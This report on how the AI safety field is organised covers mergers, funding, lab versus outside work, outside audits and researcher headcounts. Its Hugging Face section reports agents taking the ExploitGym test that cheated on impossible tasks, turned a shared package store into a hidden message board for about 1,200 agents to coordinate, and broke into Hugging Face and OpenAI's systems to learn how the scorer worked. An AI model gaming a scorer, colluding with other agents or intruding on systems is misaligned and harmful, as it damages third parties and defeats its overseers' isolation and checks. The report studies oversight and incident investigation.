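The last row shows the same curse in reverse, because any one person can veto the project. Bostrom and colleagues compared this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A large research organisation would have the same problem if ten departments each had to approve every paper.

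The 65% figure matters most for steps that are hard to undo and that one organisation can take alone, such as publishing a method that helps criminals misuse AI models or running a clumsy campaign that turns a political party against AI regulation. A harmful project of this kind may need only one funder. If it is too expensive for one funder and needs two, the chance that it is funded falls to 26%.

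Most research grants are different. If an interpretability project fails, the funder loses money and the researchers lose time, but nobody else is hurt. Being able to approach ten funders is then an advantage, since an unusual project may be good even if nine of them can't see why. Bostrom and colleagues noted that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can reverse a step, although they may still waste resources on undoing it or notice the damage too late.

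The formula also assumes that people make mistakes independently. AI safety funders often share advisers, so ten funders may behave more like three or four independent ones. This makes it less likely that one of them will back a harmful project that the others have correctly rejected. But when their shared view is wrong, most of them will probably make the same mistake.

Organisations can counter the curse without merging. A merged organisation with one decision-maker would take the harmful step 10% of the time, while ten separate organisations that voted and obeyed the result would almost never take it if their mistakes were independent. Bostrom and colleagues recommended sharing information, voting, or at least imagining how a vote would go and acting accordingly. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers.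 They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

People who can't consult one another can each require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, the true benefit of an action and the error in each person's estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act if their estimate is above zero, but if two people are deciding, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four are, at least 1. A founder who knows that several others considered a risky project and rejected it should be similarly cautious.

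An obvious objection is that some of history's most useful acts were unilateral. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues answered that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. They also suggested that an imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. Including outsiders is reasonable for whistleblowers, but it makes it easy for someone to choose imagined voters who would agree with them.

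### Why organisations don't simply grow

The reader of Hobbhahn's post had expected the growth of existing organisations to save on administration and let more people work together, but he changed his mind about expanding them. Larger organisations are harder to manage, so the savings may be smaller than expected. They also take longer to change direction, and their projects share a reputation.

Coordination gets harder as an organisation grows because more pairs of people may need to talk to each other. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 36 for nine people and 1,225 for 50. Good managers make most of those conversations unnecessary, but the field lacks good managers. The critic replied that creating a separate charity only replaces the need for a good manager with the need for a good board. That is true, but a founder can usually find a passable board faster than an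 organisation can hire and train a manager.

The reader also noted that companies often press their staff to work longer hours when they could hire more people part time. The difficulty of coordinating more people may explain this. But recruiting, training and insuring each new employee also costs money, so working hours are weak evidence about the best size for a research group.

Founders may also work harder for something they feel is theirs. One founder raised this objection with the critic, and recalled that the head of Charity Entrepreneurship gives a similar reason for launching new charities instead of hiring people to run the same projects in-house. The critic partly agreed. He expected to be less motivated and less productive inside a mediocre organisation, but thought he could do well inside a good one that left him enough freedom. Charity founders own no shares in their charities,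 so much of their motivation presumably comes from being in control, and a large organisation can give its team leaders some control too.

Growth can also make people more cautious. A former researcher at one expanding charity found that even minor articles took longer because each claim needed more checking, and that it became harder to express bold opinions that might damage another team's funding. Extra checking is often useful, but AI safety researchers sometimes need to publish a preliminary result or criticise a powerful company quickly.

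Another opponent of consolidation argued that large organisations weaken competition for donations. If two groups run one project each, a donor who chooses between them reveals which project they prefer. If each runs two projects, there are 24 possible rankings of the four. A donor might choose the first group under any of the 20 rankings that place at least one of its projects above at least one of the second group's. The donation therefore rules out only four rankings. If the groups run m and n projects, it rules out a fraction

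m! n! / (m + n)!

of all the rankings. The fraction is 1/2 for one project each, 1/6 for two each and 1/70 for four each. This would be a serious problem if thousands of small donors supplied most of the money. Professional grantmakers can ask about each project separately, and can restrict a grant to the ones they like, so the argument has less force in AI safety.

### One scandal under one roof

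The FTX collapse severely tested shared legal structures. Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States, was the legal entity behind many projects that the public knew under other names, including 80,000 Hours, Longview, BlueDot and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Effective Ventures had counted on millions of dollars from FTX. After FTX collapsed, it faced a financial crisis and an inquiry by the British charity regulator, and eventually paid $26.8 million to settle claims from FTX's bankruptcy estate. Its lawyers found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. Even so, projects that had little to do with FTX suffered. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had to stop its pledge drive because the board didn't have time to consider exceptions to a cautious general rule.

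*EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”* (Robinson, 2024) describes the reforms that followed. Every member of both boards left, and the charities hired lawyers and strengthened their checks on donors. Zach Robinson, who ran the American charity from January 2023, thought some of the changes, such as appointing chief executives, would have been wise even without a crisis. The head of Giving What We Can praised the reforms but said the restrictive policy on public statements had real drawbacks.

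Effective Ventures then decided to make all its projects independent, and its *EV updates* said that the organisation didn't expect to continue sponsoring multiple projects. Robinson still thought that sponsorship could work if people did it properly, although Effective Ventures' decision looks like strong evidence against putting many groups in one organisation. Several project leaders told him that joining had been the right choice, and other organisations were still asking to join after the collapse.

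The critic blamed poor management more than size. He guessed that Effective Ventures had about 100 staff, compared with roughly 1,600 at the Gates Foundation. He has a point, because the projects shared legal risks without working as one organisation. Still, a founder joining an umbrella charity can't easily predict how well it will cope with a crisis.

Separate legal status protects an organisation's finances better than its reputation. Leicht argued in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that AI safety organisations are so closely associated, both through actual alliances and in outsiders' eyes, that they share political risks anyway. Readers of a newspaper story about one organisation may not know or care that another has a different board.

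Very small recipients are not always safer either. FTX's charitable arm made many grants to individuals, who then had to worry about legal claims without a lawyer or an employer, whereas a large charity would have had legal staff. One commenter argued that small grantees would have been fairly safe if they had set up proper companies and kept their money separate, since few creditors would sue an organisation with little to take.

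### Recent mergers

The best example of consolidation in AI safety is Resolution, which received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team formed it with Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. They first called it Sequent, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported its launch on 15 June. It aims to employ 40 to 80 full-time equivalents within two years, which would make it one of the largest employers on McAleese's technical list.

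The institute's founders want to pursue several approaches to alignment because they expect that any one of them may fail. They also think that researchers in the same building will spot connections that separate groups would miss. Timaeus's work might reveal when during training a developer could best change a model's behaviour, but it can't determine what that behaviour should be. The institute's researchers study scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise models too capable for people to check alone. This could provide guidance on what the behaviour should be, but only if researchers understand what models learn from it.

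Advocates of fewer and larger organisations also think time is short. If superintelligence arrives in three years, separate groups that exchange ideas every six months will do so only six times, while colleagues who talk every week will do so about 150 times.

The founders' other reasons are more practical. They plan to automate much of their research, which requires engineers and a lot of computing power. AI labs may also refuse to share unreleased models with an outside group that hasn't invested heavily in security, and one large organisation can spread that cost over many projects. The founders also expected to raise money more easily together than as separate small groups. The grant from Coefficient Giving alone exceeded their initial goal of $100 million to $150 million.

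To keep some of the advantages of small groups, Resolution will let a handful of research directors, all reporting to Geoffrey Irving, choose their own projects and staff. This is close to what the critic recommended, but the arrangement will be hard to judge until a director wants to do something that Irving thinks is a mistake.

Resolution acknowledges that it may make things harder for others. It will compete for experienced researchers who could have founded their own organisations, and it doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. It has promised to recommend smaller groups to funders and may eventually make grants itself. This would help smaller groups with funding, but they would still lose potential leaders.

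In 2025, the grantmaker EA Funds, which included the Long-Term Future Fund, merged into the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) as both prepared to leave Effective Ventures. EA Funds made grants in several countries and had an annual turnover of at least $10 million, but it had only two full-time employees. CEA could provide lawyers, accountants and fundraisers.

EA Funds stopped processing new grant recommendations for June and July 2025 while staff dealt with its merger with CEA. CEA also admitted that the merger might make it harder for projects that competed with its own to get funding. The two had been a single project until 2020, when they separated so that each could focus on its own work. They reunited in 2025 because they had decided that stability mattered more than that focus.

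Mergers are uncommon among charities, partly because at least one leader has to give up power. A company can compensate departing executives with a large payment, but this is much more awkward for a charity. Suitable partners are also hard to find. One person who partly sympathised with the critic spent ten minutes reviewing a list of effective altruist organisations and found few obvious mergers. Policy groups often had good reasons to stay separate, and groups with similar missions sometimes disagreed about how to pursue them. Another reader pointed out that the list omitted most of the small AI safety groups, including Redwood, Apollo and FAR.AI.

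The critic declined to name groups that should merge because he didn't want to upset anyone. He thought the easiest to combine would be friendly groups that shared funders and weren't part of universities. Another advocate of consolidation suggested that 20 organisations of 50 people each would be better than a few large ones and many individuals, but thought that a single organisation of 1,000 would probably be the worst arrangement. The total of 1,000 people is close to McAleese's estimate for the whole of AI safety.

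### Sharing services and staff

Groups can save on administration without sharing a boss. One AI safety organiser, who worked on several small projects, wanted fewer legal and administrative bodies but opposed any concentration of power. She preferred teams of three to seven people who could start projects without asking permission. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative already does something similar for the research groups whose expenses it manages.

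Fiscal sponsorship solves only part of the critic's problem. A sponsor can handle payroll and refuse an improper payment, but it usually can't move a good engineer from one project to another or decide that two projects should merge. Sponsorship also carries some of the legal risk of a large organisation. A sponsor can reduce that risk by putting its most dangerous projects in a separate company that it owns, though this brings back some of the paperwork.

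Convergent Research runs "focused research organisations" as fairly independent projects within a larger body. Each has a leader and a specific scientific goal. A project that does well can later become a separate organisation. If a project fails but has good staff, managers can try to find them other work within the larger body.

The critic also suggested that organisations lend each other employees for fixed periods, recognise each other's hiring tests, or share a chief operating officer. Lending staff would be easy to try and would let people change teams without resigning. The main difficulty is that a group of nine loses about 11% of its staff when it lends out one person. A funder could pay for a temporary replacement, but the replacement might barely have learned the job by the time the original employee returned.

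Shared offices need less planning and make tiny teams less isolated, but they don't give anyone the authority to settle a disagreement or close a failing project.

Some functions can be centralised while the groups remain separate. Open Philanthropy, before it became Coefficient Giving, handed Kairos its funding for most university AI safety groups. The student groups kept their own organisers, and Open Philanthropy no longer had to process many small grants. However, a group that Kairos rejects has fewer other funders to apply to.

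China has a looser arrangement. The *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describe CnAISDA, a network through which several Chinese institutions discuss AI risks with foreigners and advise their own government. It has no staff and almost no budget. It can present a common position abroad without forcing the government to choose one institution over the others. Such a network is good for diplomacy, but it would do little to help a research group that needs an accountant or ten more engineers.

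### Seeding many groups and closing most

Funders could also start many small organisations and later concentrate their money on the best. The critic considered this a legitimate strategy if funders announced it in advance, encouraged successful groups to grow and quickly stopped supporting the others. He didn't think effective altruist funders did this.

The last condition matters a great deal. Suppose a funder gives 20 groups $150,000 each for a year, $3 million in total, and finds that two are worth expanding. Funding the other 18 for another year at the same level would cost a further $2.7 million and keep their staff away from better jobs.

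EA Funds adopted the first half of the strategy in 2026, when it launched the Transformative AI Fund. The fund expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and hopes that a few great successes will justify the rest. Its grants will typically be below $150,000, and it started with about $1 million, enough for about seven grants of that size. Its managers think that organisations are now scarcer than money, and that a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot happens. They hope larger funders will later support the successful groups, but they haven't said how they will tell the others to stop.

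The fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers wanted to step back. The old fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explained that they closed it rather than pass it to new people because they felt that donors had trusted them personally. Some of them planned to go on making grants part time elsewhere.

Other recent closures were less orderly. Arkose encouraged experienced machine-learning professionals to work on AI safety and spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. Over about a year, it applied to all the major funders for this kind of work. Most gave little or no feedback. Arkose closed in 2025, when it was running out of money.

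Arkose reported that 78% of participants said the first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% gave feedback, so the figure represents about 126 people, and they answered immediately after the call. A funder could reasonably have wanted better evidence. Still, if the funders had explained their doubts earlier, Arkose could have tried to answer them or closed sooner. A larger training organisation might also have taken over the calls, which needed little more than a few good advisers and a list of contacts.

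The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the United States Congress for strong safety laws, closed in the same year. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, had warned that it would have to shut within 30 days unless it found new donors, and that closing would damage its relationships with Congress. The centre had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. A former employee partly blamed the closure on funders' high standards for advocacy, but also said that the centre had hired too quickly and that two early members had left over disagreements about its direction.

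A larger policy organisation could have maintained some of those relationships. But the centre existed partly to promote a licensing system for advanced AI, which was more ambitious than the laws most other groups were seeking, and a merger might have ended that work anyway. Its staff compiled internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor.

Organisations that support others can run out of money too. AI Safety Support, which advised newcomers and helped small projects, had closed some years earlier. One organiser had proposed funding it to employ 50 people so that it could offer many existing projects some financial security. A commenter on *Shutting down AI Safety Support* blamed the closure entirely on a lack of funding, and warned that a later grant couldn't simply restart it because unpaid staff tend to find other jobs.

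## The case for working inside frontier labs, and for staying outside

Safety researchers at a frontier lab don't have to apply for grants, and their team won't close because a funder is slow to reply. Labs also have unreleased models, far more computing power than any nonprofit, and the final say over what they deploy. Outside researchers can criticise the labs more freely, but they often need a lab's permission to study its systems.

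### What the labs offer

Some safety problems are almost impossible to study from outside. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models. To assess whether AI agents used inside the companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission, METR needed to read the models' private reasoning and learn how the companies monitored them. The assessment covered one month, while a lab's own staff can follow the same models all year.

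Computing power matters too. Between late July and mid-August 2026, three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hobbhahn's starter package would have given a team of five about the same amount to cover six months of living and work expenses.

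People inside a lab can also fix the problems they find. An outside evaluator who discovers that a model deceives its users can report it, but only the developer can retrain the model. And the labs employ many of the field's most experienced researchers, a strong attraction for newcomers when mentors are scarce elsewhere.

Even staff don't always have access, though. OpenAI told METR that it had encrypted the main model behind the break-in and that its own researchers couldn't use it.

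### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy in November 2025 after nearly seven years. He had led a team that investigated how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He moved to Anthropic to help write the specification for its model, Claude. His account of the decision is especially useful because he accepted several of the arguments against it.

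One objection to the job itself was that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their specifications, which a better specification would do little to prevent. Writing a rule against taking over the world is much easier than making a model follow it. Carlsmith gave this some weight, but he thought an obedient model could still cause a catastrophe if its instructions were badly chosen. A specification also affects other dangers, such as a model helping someone seize power. He thought his background suited him to the work, and he expected to learn a lot from people who might put his ideas about alignment into practice.

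Some critics think that nobody concerned about safety should work for a company that speeds up a dangerous race. Carlsmith replied that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, although he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He thought that a lab can set an example in testing for danger, publish credible evidence of that danger and support regulation, and that a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall.

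He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that this technology would destroy humanity's future, and that a wiser world would forbid every company, including his new employer, Anthropic, from building superintelligence with current knowledge. He could imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if nobody else did.

Carlsmith also took seriously the worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. Its staff may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise the company, and if Anthropic goes wrong, a large part of the field goes wrong with it. Some of its people might also do more good elsewhere. He said he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on this, because Anthropic was clearly the best place for the work he had in mind and because colleagues with similar concerns could help one another.

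That reply depends on how unusual the job is. Outsiders can comment on Claude's specification, but only Anthropic can decide what goes into it. An interpretability researcher choosing between Anthropic and Goodfire might be able to do a similar project at either, and the harm from concentration could then decide the choice. Carlsmith didn't estimate that harm. Each recruit's contribution to it is small enough to discount easily, even if a hundred people making the same choice would do the field real damage.

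### His terms and his shares

Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith settled what he could publish. The company has to approve anything he writes about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps the communications staff informally updated about his plans. If he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wanted to, he would regard that as a strong reason to leave.

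These terms are generous, but the approval rule covers the subjects readers would learn most about from him. He also expected informal pressure and lack of time to affect his writing somewhat.

Readers were more worried about his shares in Anthropic. One asked why someone who helps judge whether a model is safe should stand to lose a fortune by saying it isn't. An Anthropic employee with shares replied that they barely thought about the shares' value when arguing for commercially costly decisions. Another reader pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. A third thought owning shares might help inside the company, because a call for an expensive delay is more persuasive from someone who would also lose money from it. But they agreed that outsiders find it easier to trust someone without shares.

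In his reply, he agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would do a lot to reduce it. He planned to accept them anyway, at least at first. He might donate some of the money, but he also wanted it for his family, his own projects and the freedom to change jobs. He said he might give up the shares later if his role or the situation changed.

A lab could avoid much of this conflict by paying its safety staff the same amount in cash instead of equity. Until a lab does so, the conflict will be worst for the largest decisions. For example, an employee who recommended that Anthropic leave the race would lose a lot of money if the company followed that advice.

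### What outsiders can do

People outside the labs can publish without asking an employer, and readers are more likely to believe them. Many people dismiss AI companies' warnings about extinction as advertising. Governments also use outside expertise. For example, METR helps the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI, and works with Britain's AI Security Institute.

Labs have little reason to pay for some useful work. Epoch AI maintains a public tracker of data centres, which helps outsiders see how fast the companies are expanding. Coefficient Giving granted $2.74 million for it in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Labs have even less reason to fund campaigns for binding limits on AI, since they would have to obey those limits. Carlsmith thought people inside a lab could help with such campaigns too, for instance by sharing evidence of danger.

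Outsiders can also change how labs operate. METR worked out an early version of a policy in which a developer strengthens its safeguards as tests show its models becoming more capable. Many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea.

An outsider who wants a lab's private information has to give up some freedom. METR did its first evaluations for OpenAI and Anthropic under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, because it lacked the necessary access and had no right to share its findings outside the labs. METR now sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

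The terms had improved by the time of the *Frontier Risk Report*. The four companies couldn't veto the report, but they could redact private information. Any of them could also have withdrawn partway through without the public finding out. METR admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to its conclusions.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a program through one particular flaw, but the test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and one of them turned part of the store into a message board.

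OpenAI invited three investigators to its offices. Two were from METR, including Ajeya Cotra, who used to handle Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

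The investigators also cast doubt on OpenAI's first explanation of the motive, which, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that the agents wanted to steal solutions. The agents had already worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as solutions, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so hiding the answers better wouldn't have stopped them.

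OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. METR estimates that the final collection covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

OpenAI still set important limits:

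- It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems.
- The investigation covered seven agreed questions. It couldn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had contained more than 100.

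METR said that these removals weren't important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

There were also more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, too many for three people to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents involved. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and METR couldn't rule out that it had sometimes lied.

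The version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong drew sharp criticism of OpenAI. One reader argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could edit it and decline to invite METR next time. The same reader suggested that governments might have to force labs to accept investigators with powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Another pointed out that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return when their first access proved inadequate.

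METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging labs from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its judgement calls. The investigation is good evidence about what the agents did that week, but much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI has a wider problem, because the investigators had agreed not to look into that. OpenAI's own staff could presumably look into it, but they would need the company's permission to publish.

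### How METR is paid

METR takes no funding from AI companies and no donations made or directed by employees of frontier labs, so it can't benefit from the large sums Anthropic's staff have pledged to charity. Its money comes mainly from foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, along with a small contract from the European AI Office.

The rules leave some connections to the industry in place. METR accepts free use of the labs' models, including for its own research and engineering. It also receives grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, may hold much of his wealth in AI. A lab can still withdraw access to its models even if METR refuses its money, and METR would find that access much harder to replace than funding.

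The policy is also expensive. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said that the labs' arguments for the safety of their models were getting more complex, so METR needed people who might otherwise work at a lab. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries competitive with those at the top labs. But it can't offer shares, which make up a large part of many lab employees' pay.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) supports charging labs market rates for evaluations, as long as the fee never depends on the result. Employees with a financial interest in a lab don't work on its evaluations. Charging labs makes it easier for Apollo to expand because it doesn't need a donor for every evaluation, but a lab that dislikes Apollo's findings can stop hiring it.

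### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois will make one kind of outside scrutiny compulsory from 2028, when large AI developers must start hiring an independent auditor every year. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and New York regulate the same companies but don't require an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). New York originally passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

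The auditor has to check whether the developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks, whether it has followed the plan, and whether its internal controls work. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the plan is good enough or the models are safe. The audit will therefore differ considerably from METR's two investigations:

| | *Frontier Risk Report* | Hugging Face investigation | Illinois audit |
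|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the lab refuse?** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Subject** | Whether internal agents could escape human control | Seven questions about one attack | Whether the lab has followed the Act and its own plan |
| **Access** | Best internal models and private information | Transcripts, messages and staff, but not the main model | All materials reasonably necessary |
| **What the lab can redact** | Its private information | Any non-public information | Mainly trade secrets and security details |
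| **Payment from the lab** | None, but free use of models | None, but about $400,000 of free computing | Allowed, if it doesn't depend on the result |

The right of access is the biggest improvement. A developer can still make auditors work on its premises and restrict their notes, but it can't withdraw from the audit when the questions become uncomfortable. A developer that fails to arrange an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The first fine would be at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger incentive.

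It's hard to predict how much work the law will create for auditors. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* includes a projection that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But each developer needs only one audit a year, however many models it has, so the number of audits could stay small.

It is also unclear who will audit the AI developers. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objected that no profession of AI auditors exists and that the Illinois bill did nothing to create one. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, agreed that nobody was ready but expected a profession to develop. They pointed to Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894, when electrical fires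 were common. They thought that accounting firms understood auditing but still had to build AI expertise. AI evaluators had that expertise, but many had research relationships with the labs, which the law forbids, according to the paper.

They probably overstated the last point. The Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but explicitly allows the developer to pay for the audit. A joint research project isn't obviously a financial interest, though large amounts of free computing power might be. The two authors also co-founded an AI assurance company, which might compete with the evaluators for this work.

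Accounting firms will probably sign most of the audits and either hire AI specialists or pay organisations like Apollo for technical help. Another part of the law may suit evaluators better. Each developer's plan must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its reports on new models must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer might be able to report that it used none, but this would look bad if its competitors had used several.

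Audit fees would make outside organisations less dependent on philanthropists but more dependent on labs, because each lab chooses its auditor and could pick a less demanding one the following year. METR could perhaps audit a lab for free, but its donors would then be paying for a rich company to meet a legal obligation.

### Which work suits which setting

Work that directly changes a lab's systems gains most from being done inside the lab. This includes writing specifications, improving how the newest models are trained, and monitoring the agents the lab uses for its own research. Outsiders can propose better methods, but they usually can't test them on the most capable models and can never deploy them.

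Investigating incidents, advising regulators and campaigning for limits on AI are better done outside the labs, because their value depends on public trust or on freedom to oppose the labs. Even for outside groups, access to the labs can be a disadvantage. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, partly to keep good relationships with them. A group that relies only on public information doesn't have these relationships to protect, so it would be better placed to publish the scorecard of AI companies that Coefficient Giving wants.

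Much technical research, such as Redwood's early work on AI control, can begin outside labs and move inside later. Interpretability researchers can try a method on models that anyone can download, then ask a lab to test it on a newer one. Outsiders can also sometimes work inside a lab temporarily without becoming employees. In early 2026, METR drew on an embedded red-teaming exercise, proposed by a member of Anthropic's staff, in which testers attack a company's defences from within to find weaknesses.

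## Do new organisations draw researchers away from the labs?

Some grantmakers hope that new independent organisations will reduce the labs' share of safety researchers. To do that, the organisations have to hire people who would otherwise have joined a lab, and then keep them. Nobody has measured either directly, so the evidence consists of rough headcounts, surveys, interviews and a few public arguments about particular employers.

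### How many researchers the labs employ

McAleese's technical list has 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, a total of 90 out of 645, or 14%. A participant in an online argument about Anthropic's ties to effective altruism gave a far higher figure, saying that Anthropic alone employed more than half of the movement's safety talent, weighted by ability. When someone doubted this, the participant guessed about 55% and said they had made spreadsheets over the years and checked the number with other people.

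The two estimates cover different groups. McAleese's list includes British civil servants and a research group at Peking University, while the 55% figure covers only people connected with effective altruism, many of whom Anthropic has hired. The 55% figure may also include Anthropic employees who care about safety but work on something else.

The disagreement is largely about which Anthropic employees to count, because weighting by ability can't explain the whole gap. Anthropic has only 6% of the FTEs on McAleese's list, so to reach 55%, each of its 40 safety researchers would have to count for as much as 18 people elsewhere. If Anthropic had 150 safety researchers, a weight of five would be enough.

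McAleese's figures for the labs are probably too low. He based them partly on published research, which misses people whose work stays inside the company. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members. Elizabeth Barnes of METR named from memory 30 people at Anthropic who had previously worked on technical safety elsewhere. She thought there were probably about 30 more she was less sure of.

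A newer count comes from Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, who found about 373 full-time safety staff at four labs, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of them, while xAI had two or three. Substituting her total for McAleese's 90 gives the labs a much larger share of the field:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Labs' share of technical staff, McAleese's count | 14% |
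| Labs' share of technical staff, using Olson's count for the labs | 40% |
| Labs' share of technical and governance staff, using Olson's count for the labs | 27% |
| Anthropic's share of effective altruist safety talent, weighted by ability | 55% |

The 40% is probably too high. Olson's figure for OpenAI is 13 times McAleese's. A few months of hiring can't explain that difference, so she must have used a wider definition of safety work. Some of these people also do jobs that independent organisations don't offer. According to MATS, labs often move their own software engineers into the roles that put safety research into practice, because those engineers already know the company's systems. A new nonprofit wouldn't normally compete for them.

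The labs' share may also be rising. Ryan Kidd of MATS said in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, while the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling. He has estimated that the number of safety researchers grows by only 25% a year. If all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs belonged to a team that tripled in a year, the company would account for 80 of the field's roughly 160 new positions, and its share of the field would rise from 6% to 15%. Another year at those rates would raise it to 36%. Anthropic can't keep tripling its team for long, but independent organisations would have to grow unusually fast just to stop the labs' share from increasing.

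### Where METR found its staff

Displacement is the share of a new organisation's staff who would otherwise have done AI safety work elsewhere. METR is a useful case because Barnes and a critic argued publicly about displacement there, discussing staff almost one by one.

Barnes wrote that only two or three of METR's employees had been working full time on technical AI safety when they joined. She said she tracked this because she didn't want to pull people away from other good work. The critic looked through METR's staff and recognised about half the names as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years. One had worked at Redwood, for example, and another had done a PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The critic thought the people they recognised would probably be working on a related project if METR didn't exist.

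Barnes then went through the critic's 14 names. She had hired one person straight after an undergraduate degree and another partway through a PhD in theoretical computer science. Others had done safety research only part time or as summer fellows, and several weren't technical researchers. More than one had personal circumstances that made it hard to take other jobs. But she accepted that a few of the 14 counted, including herself, and added someone the critic had missed, which brings her own count to at least four.

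METR had 31 FTEs on McAleese's list, so Barnes's first figure would mean displacement of less than 10%, while the critic's would mean about half. The figures differ because Barnes asked whether people had left a safety job, while the critic asked whether they would otherwise have found one. The critic's question is the right one for displacement, but a connection to the field is only weak evidence of what someone would have done next. A student who has spent two summers on AI safety might join another safety group or become an ordinary software engineer.

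Neither of them estimated how many METR employees would have gone to a lab instead. METR presumably diverted some, since Barnes has said it needs people who might otherwise work at a lab. Another participant thought METR and Apollo were the most popular destinations for AI safety talent after the labs. Someone objected that Britain's AI Security Institute was much bigger. McAleese's list supports this, showing the institute with as many technical staff as METR and Apollo combined.

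### The trade-off between adding people and diverting them

A new organisation can avoid drawing researchers away from the labs by hiring people whom nobody else in the field will employ. In an older comment, Kidd said that MATS accepted about 15% of applicants and that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety, who couldn't find better options. Hobbhahn wanted new organisations to employ these people. Hiring them would enlarge the field, and few of them would otherwise have joined Anthropic.

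A funder that mainly wants more safety research should prefer founders who will recruit from outside the field, whereas one that mainly wants fewer researchers at the labs should prefer founders who can win over candidates with lab offers. Nearly all of those candidates would have done safety research anyway, so the funder is paying mostly for their independence from the labs.

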